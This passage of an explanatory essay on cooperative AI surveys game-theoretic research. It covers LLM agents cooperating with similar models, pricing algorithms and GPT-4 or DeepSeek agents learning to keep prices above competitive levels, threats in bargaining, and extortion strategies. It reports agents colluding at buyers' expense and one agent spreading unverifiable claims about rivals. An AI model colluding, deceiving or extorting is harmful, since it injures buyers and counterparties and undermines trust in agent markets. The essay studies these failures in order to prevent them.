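Six of the nine models behaved roughly like this. They always defected at 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. In its reasoning, it tended to assume that it couldn't affect its partner's choice, and on that assumption errands are the better choice even against an exact copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never when the score was much higher.

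The models also rely too heavily on the score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the score even when the prompt said it came from comparing random coin tosses. In another test, Kundu and colleagues based the score on how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions. The answers differed so much that the models almost always defected and earned 1.02 on average, where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2. When the models instead rated their own similarity after reading each other's answers and explanations, their ratings were much higher and they earned 1.62.

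By an outcome definition, that mistake made them more cooperative. It would also make them easy to cheat, because an agent could fake a high score and then defect.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 models in four games and also found that cooperation increased when similar models played each other. But a rule based on a similarity score works only if the agents are disposed to reason about the score in a particular way, and how an agent makes such decisions is one of the strategic properties on Tilli's list.

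### Which agent would a customer choose?

The usual objection to building cooperative agents is that nobody would buy them. If Alice expects a single encounter with an unknown robot, she loses 1 by choosing a robot that always cleans. Students in the Cooperative AI Foundation's course are given an exercise to explain why AI companies would avoid training their agents to dislike inequality unless they faced outside pressure or had an agreement with their competitors. A likely answer is that if only one company trained its agents this way, it would be selling agents that make concessions to its rivals' agents.

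This objection is strong against altruism but much weaker against other cooperative properties. Alice has good reason to want a robot that notices Pareto improvements, or one that keeps its promises even when breaking them would benefit her. If other robots can tell that hers keeps its promises, they may agree to share the cleaning, and she gets 2 instead of 1. But they can tell only if someone keeps records or tests robots and publishes the results. How well trustworthy robots sell may therefore depend on the rules.

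Defenders of the rules view add that a platform can't choose its users' agents. An instruction to be kind helps only if the people who deploy the agents include it, and the owner of a selfish agent has no reason to.

But rules always leave gaps, and an agent that cooperates only when it benefits from doing so will exploit them. In the simulated marketplace, the most damaging attack was to spread claims about other traders' intentions. Honest agents could check claims about past trades against a public ledger, but they could not check claims about what someone was planning. An agent with a strong propensity for honesty would not have made such claims, even if no one could catch it. Rules can also help agents cooperate against outsiders, and a contract between two selfish agents gives neither a reason to care about anyone else.

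Agents also need some ability to benefit from these rules. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator when delegating was in their own interest. The scores in *CoopEval* therefore measure how well a model understands incentives at least as much as how well the mechanisms work, and they are little evidence of how the model would behave if the mechanism failed. Researchers could test this by removing the mechanism without warning and recording which agents keep cooperating, and for how long.

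In some situations, none of the usual rules for encouraging cooperation is available. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war, a game that happens only once. There would be no later round in which to punish a defector, and no court could enforce a contract afterwards. States advised by AI systems in such a crisis would depend much more on the dispositions that designers had built into those systems. Testing the systems in toy games can't provide much reassurance about those dispositions, and nobody can run a realistic trial.

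## Cooperation obtained by threats or at others' expense

Agents that cooperate reliably can still do harm. The trust and contracts that help housemates keep a shared kitchen clean would also help two shops overcharge their customers. A deal may also leave both parties better off than a fight only because one of them threatened to start it.

### Two shops raise their prices

Suppose ten people each want a lamp. Eight would pay up to 10 for one, and two would pay up to 6. Alice and Bob each own a shop, and a lamp costs either shop 2. Each shop has a pricing agent that charges either 5 or 8. If the prices match, the shops share the buyers equally. If they differ, everyone goes to the cheaper shop except one loyal customer of the other shop, who would pay up to 10. A buyer's gain is what the lamp is worth to them minus its price.

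| Prices | Alice's profit | Bob's profit | Buyers' gain | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 5 | 15 | 15 | 42 | 72 |
| Alice 8, Bob 5 | 6 | 27 | 39 | 72 |
| Both charge 8 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 64 |

For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 8 is cooperation. Charging 8 gives both shops more than the only Nash equilibrium does, and it maximizes their joint profit. The game also meets all three conditions for a Markov social dilemma. A shop that undercuts the other is a defector by Turner's definition, since it gains 3 while the shops' total falls by 15. If the shops compete every day, grim trigger can sustain the high price as long as they value tomorrow's profit at least a quarter as much as today's. But the buyers lose 26, more than the 18 the shops gain.

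Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a separate kind of failure from conflict. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually secret and at somebody else's expense, so training agents to avoid conflict does not prevent it. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people generally want firms to compete on price, and that researchers can study how learning agents come to cooperate so that they can stop such cooperation.

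### What pricing agents do

Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium price of a single round). They kept prices high by punishing price cuts for a period and then gradually returning to cooperation. Clifton and Riché deliberately gave their learners a similar pattern of punishment and forgiveness.

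Hammond and colleagues also describe a study of real markets, which found that German petrol stations' adoption of pricing algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition.

Language models can price above the competitive level without a training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of its competitor being a machine. One version of the instructions repeated the importance of profit. The other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, although this gave the agents no new information. Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions, but they rose further under the first, where total profits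 came close to those of a monopolist that owned both firms.

The agents' plans to avoid a price war were part of the reason for their high prices. Fish and colleagues restarted the simulations from earlier points and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. On average, this raised the agent's next price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. The main results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

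When AI agents set prices, the mismatches that make cooperation fail between separately trained learners often protect buyers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two patient agents built on DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. With three patient agents it was 36%, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made little difference (21%), because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

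How a seller sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, a setting where most ordinary learning algorithms end up near the competitive price. Language models that chose a new price every round, using a full record of past prices, kept prices high when they played copies of themselves. Models that instead chose a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds, using summaries of past results, moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers mixed different set-ups, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both charged more than cost.

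Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. The word also fits poorly with one of their results, in which two copies of UCB, an algorithm that learns only from its own profits, were still charging close to the maximum price after ten million rounds. Algorithms that don't use each other's prices can hardly be said to have an understanding. A definition of cooperation that requires a shared aim would exclude this case, but one based on the sellers' payoffs would include it. The buyers pay the same either way, and Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should therefore look at prices rather than how the agents arrived at them.

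### Whose interests count

Even if a definition of cooperation also counts the buyers' interests, charging 8 is still Pareto-optimal as long as nobody can make side payments, because any lower price would hurt a shop. A definition that excludes collusion therefore needs a stronger condition than Pareto-optimality.

One candidate is the total for everyone, which falls from 72 to 64 when both shops charge 8. Under this condition, undercutting is no longer a defection, because the buyers gain 23 and the shops together lose 15. But if a buyer's gain counts for less than about 65% of a shop's, undercutting is a defection again. An agent would also have to know what a lamp is worth to each buyer, which sellers rarely know. The condition also permits harm to buyers whenever the shops gain more than the buyers lose.

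A stricter condition is that cooperation must leave no outsider worse off. Like mutual gain, this condition needs a baseline. When both shops charge 8, the buyers are worse off than under competition but still 16 better off than if neither shop existed. The condition also excludes too much. If Alice and Bob share a delivery van and cut their prices, a third shop may lose customers. If their robots work together to keep out a burglar, the burglar loses. Most people would call both cases cooperation, so the condition would have to count only harms that the outsider has a right to avoid. The definition would then depend on a theory of rights.

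It can also be hard to tell who the outsiders are. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a finding that online platforms and sellers can independently learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. The shoppers are outsiders to this arrangement, even though their own agents take part in the market.

Another option is to keep the definition and accept that some cooperation is bad. Hammond and colleagues in effect do this when they call collusion unwanted cooperation. This fits ordinary speech, since people say that burglars cooperate. But then "make the agents more cooperative" is no longer a safe instruction to a designer, who also has to decide which agents should cooperate and on what.

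### The price of a threat

Threats can distort a deal even when no outsider is involved. Suppose Alice and Bob can divide 10 units if they agree, and get nothing otherwise. The Nash rule gives each 5.

Now suppose that Alice can credibly impose a loss of 4 on Bob if they don't agree. The disagreement point becomes (0, −4). If Alice gets x, the product of their gains is x × (10 − x + 4), which is largest at x = 7, so Alice gets 7 and Bob gets 3. The deal is even by the rule's measure, because each is 7 better off than if talks had failed.

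Bob gains from the deal relative to the original disagreement point, not just relative to Alice's threat, since 3 is more than 0. A test that requires only that both parties do better than at that point therefore accepts the deal. It would reject the deal only if Alice could threaten a loss of more than 10, because the deal would then leave Bob with less than 0. To exclude the (7, 3) deal, the test has to use the original disagreement point to determine how the parties divide the gain, as well as whether there is one.

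The division alone doesn't show whether anybody made a threat. If Alice could instead earn 4 elsewhere, the disagreement point would be (4, 0) and the Nash rule would again give her 7, but few people would object to that. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) uses a similar distinction to classify messages between language models. A message is a threat if the sender in effect says it will make the other side worse off unless that side changes its demands. Mentioning what will happen if talks fail counts only if the sender uses it as leverage.

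Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his bargaining theory to threats. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that each player in this model first chooses what to do if talks fail, and the bargaining solution then depends on those choices. When Alice and Bob are dividing 10 units, Alice's share is 5 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, where d₁ and d₂ are her and Bob's disagreement payoffs. She should therefore threaten the action that hurts Bob most relative to herself. Even if she would lose 3 units by carrying out the threat, making it raises her share from 5 to 5.5 if Bob would lose 4 and believes her.

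This has some support as a prediction. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gives the solution a firmer foundation and extends it to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. It has a serious drawback as a standard for designing agents, because it rewards people for finding new ways to hurt each other. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor gives the example of someone who gains an option that they don't care about but that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under a rule of this kind, they can demand $500 for not using it.

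If weapons cost something to build, the result is another prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay 1 for the power to impose a loss of 4. If neither does, each gets 5. If only Alice does, she gets 7 − 1 = 6 and Bob gets 3. If both do, the threats cancel out, and each gets 5 − 1 = 4. Each is better off by 1 with the weapon, whatever the other does, so both buy weapons they never use and get 4 instead of 5.

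### Baselines without threats

Diffractor proposes that the baseline be an equilibrium, in which each party does what is best for itself if talks fail. This excludes threats that nobody would want to carry out.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, takes a stricter view, rejecting both the threat point and the outcome of ordinary non-cooperative behaviour as starting points for bargaining. His "proviso" rules out improving one's own position by making others worse off.

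The table compares the baselines in three cases. Each cell gives Alice's share of the 10 units if she and Bob divide the gain over the baseline equally.

| What Alice can do if talks fail | Strongest threat | Equilibrium | Gauthier's proviso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Bob 4, at a cost of 1 to herself | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost Bob 4 and gain 1, for example by stealing from him | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Earn 4 elsewhere | 7 | 7 | 7 |

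The equilibrium baseline doesn't help Bob when Alice would benefit from harming him. It is also ambiguous when she would neither gain nor lose by harming him, because both choices are then equally good for her. Diffractor acknowledges that there may be many equilibria, and that the proposal is hard to extend to more than two parties. A reader of the post added that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. Alice could, for example, deploy an agent that slightly enjoys hurting Bob, and its threat would then count as sincere.

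Gauthier's baseline gives the most intuitive results here, but applying it requires deciding what counts as making another person worse off. If one firm fishes heavily, the other catches less. Whether this violates the proviso depends on who has a right to the fish. Gauthier uses the proviso to derive rights to person and property, so a designer who adopts his baseline also adopts a contested theory of ownership. Koons (1994) criticises the baseline on other grounds, arguing that defining fairness is essentially a coordination problem. If so, even a well-supported baseline is useful only if the other party also adopts it.

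Diffractor shows that any rule that ignores threats must also give up the formal principle that having more options never hurts. In the game of chicken, a driver whose car can't turn does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If the same driver gets a working steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving.

An agent that refuses to give in to threats risks having them carried out. Suppose Bob's agent refuses every deal that rests on a threat. A fraction q of opponents will carry out the threat anyway, leaving Bob with −4, while the rest will see that threatening is pointless and agree to 5 each. On average he gets 5 − 9q, compared with 3 if his agent always gives in, so refusing is better only if q is below two ninths. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent can use the power to make commitments either to make threats or to defend itself against them.

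A ban on all threats would be too broad because it would also rule out tit-for-tat, which relies on a threat. The proviso allows tit-for-tat. A robot that stops cleaning only withdraws a benefit, but a fishing agent that cuts the other firm's nets to win a larger share leaves that firm worse off than if the two had never met.

### Agents that give way

An agent can also reach agreement by conceding almost everything. If Bob's agent accepts any offer above zero, Alice's agent can keep 9.9 of the 10 units. Both owners gain, the total is as large as possible, and Alice's agent has made no threat except to walk away.

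The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a more systematic version of this. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. With the kitchen payoffs, where mutual defection gives each owner 1, an extortionate strategy enforces

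Alice's payoff − 1 = χ × (Bob's payoff − 1),

where χ is a number above 1 that Alice's side chooses.

The extortionate robot described earlier, which returns 60% of the other robot's cleaning, shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice has this robot. If Bob's robot cleans on a fraction y of days, in any pattern, Alice's cleans on a fraction 0.6y. Each cleaning lowers the payoff of the robot's owner by 1 and raises the other owner's by 2, so Alice's average daily gain over mutual defection is 2y − 0.6y = 1.4y, and Bob's is 1.2y − y = 0.2y. Her gain is always seven times his. Bob can increase his gain only by increasing hers, and he does best if his robot cleans every day. The table shows the payoffs in that case.

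| Share of Bob's cleaning that Alice's robot returns | χ | Alice | Bob | Bob's part of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 71% | 3 | 2.29 | 1.43 | 25% |
| 60% | 7 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 12.5% |

All three outcomes are Pareto-optimal and leave both owners better off than mutual defection. The top row is tit-for-tat, which *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* describes as the special case where χ is 1, so reciprocity and extortion differ only in the value of χ.

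*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) later showed that extortion can't be the final outcome of evolution, although it can help cooperation emerge. One reason is that successful extortioners spread until they meet each other, and cooperation between them then dies out. This limit on extortion is weaker when the two sides come from separate populations, and the same paper suggests that a host species could use extortion to enslave the organisms living inside it. A company whose agents deal only with customers' agents is in a similar position, because any extortioners among them never meet each other.

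Experiments with people have given mixed results. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier study in which people cooperated half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, so generosity earned more. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when sessions were long and people knew they were playing a computer. Under those conditions, more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People may punish unfairness less readily when they know a machine is responsible. If so, human resistance would be less likely to keep AI agents fair.

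Requiring each owner to receive at least a quarter of the joint gain would exclude extortion with χ above 3. But there is no mathematical reason to choose a quarter over a third, and a minimum of one half would exclude every unequal deal.

A minimum share can also block deals that both parties want. Suppose the hall cancels the Stravinsky concert, so Alice and Bob can only go to Bach, which is worth 4 to her and 1 to him. Bob would get a fifth of the joint gain, so a minimum of a quarter would keep both at home. The result also depends on the units used to measure each owner's utility. Comparing each owner's gain with the most that owner could have gained, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does, solves both problems. Bob gets all he could from the Bach concert, but only about 13% of what he could from the kitchen when Alice's robot returns 60% of the cleaning.

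Bob's robot still has to enforce the minimum by refusing to clean for less. Each day it refuses, Bob loses 0.2 and Alice loses 1.4, so she has much more reason to give way. *Outlearning extortioners* finds that such "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. However, *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortioners hold out against them if coming out ahead brings an additional reward. If Alice's robot can't learn, Bob's refusal hurts both owners for as long as they share the kitchen.
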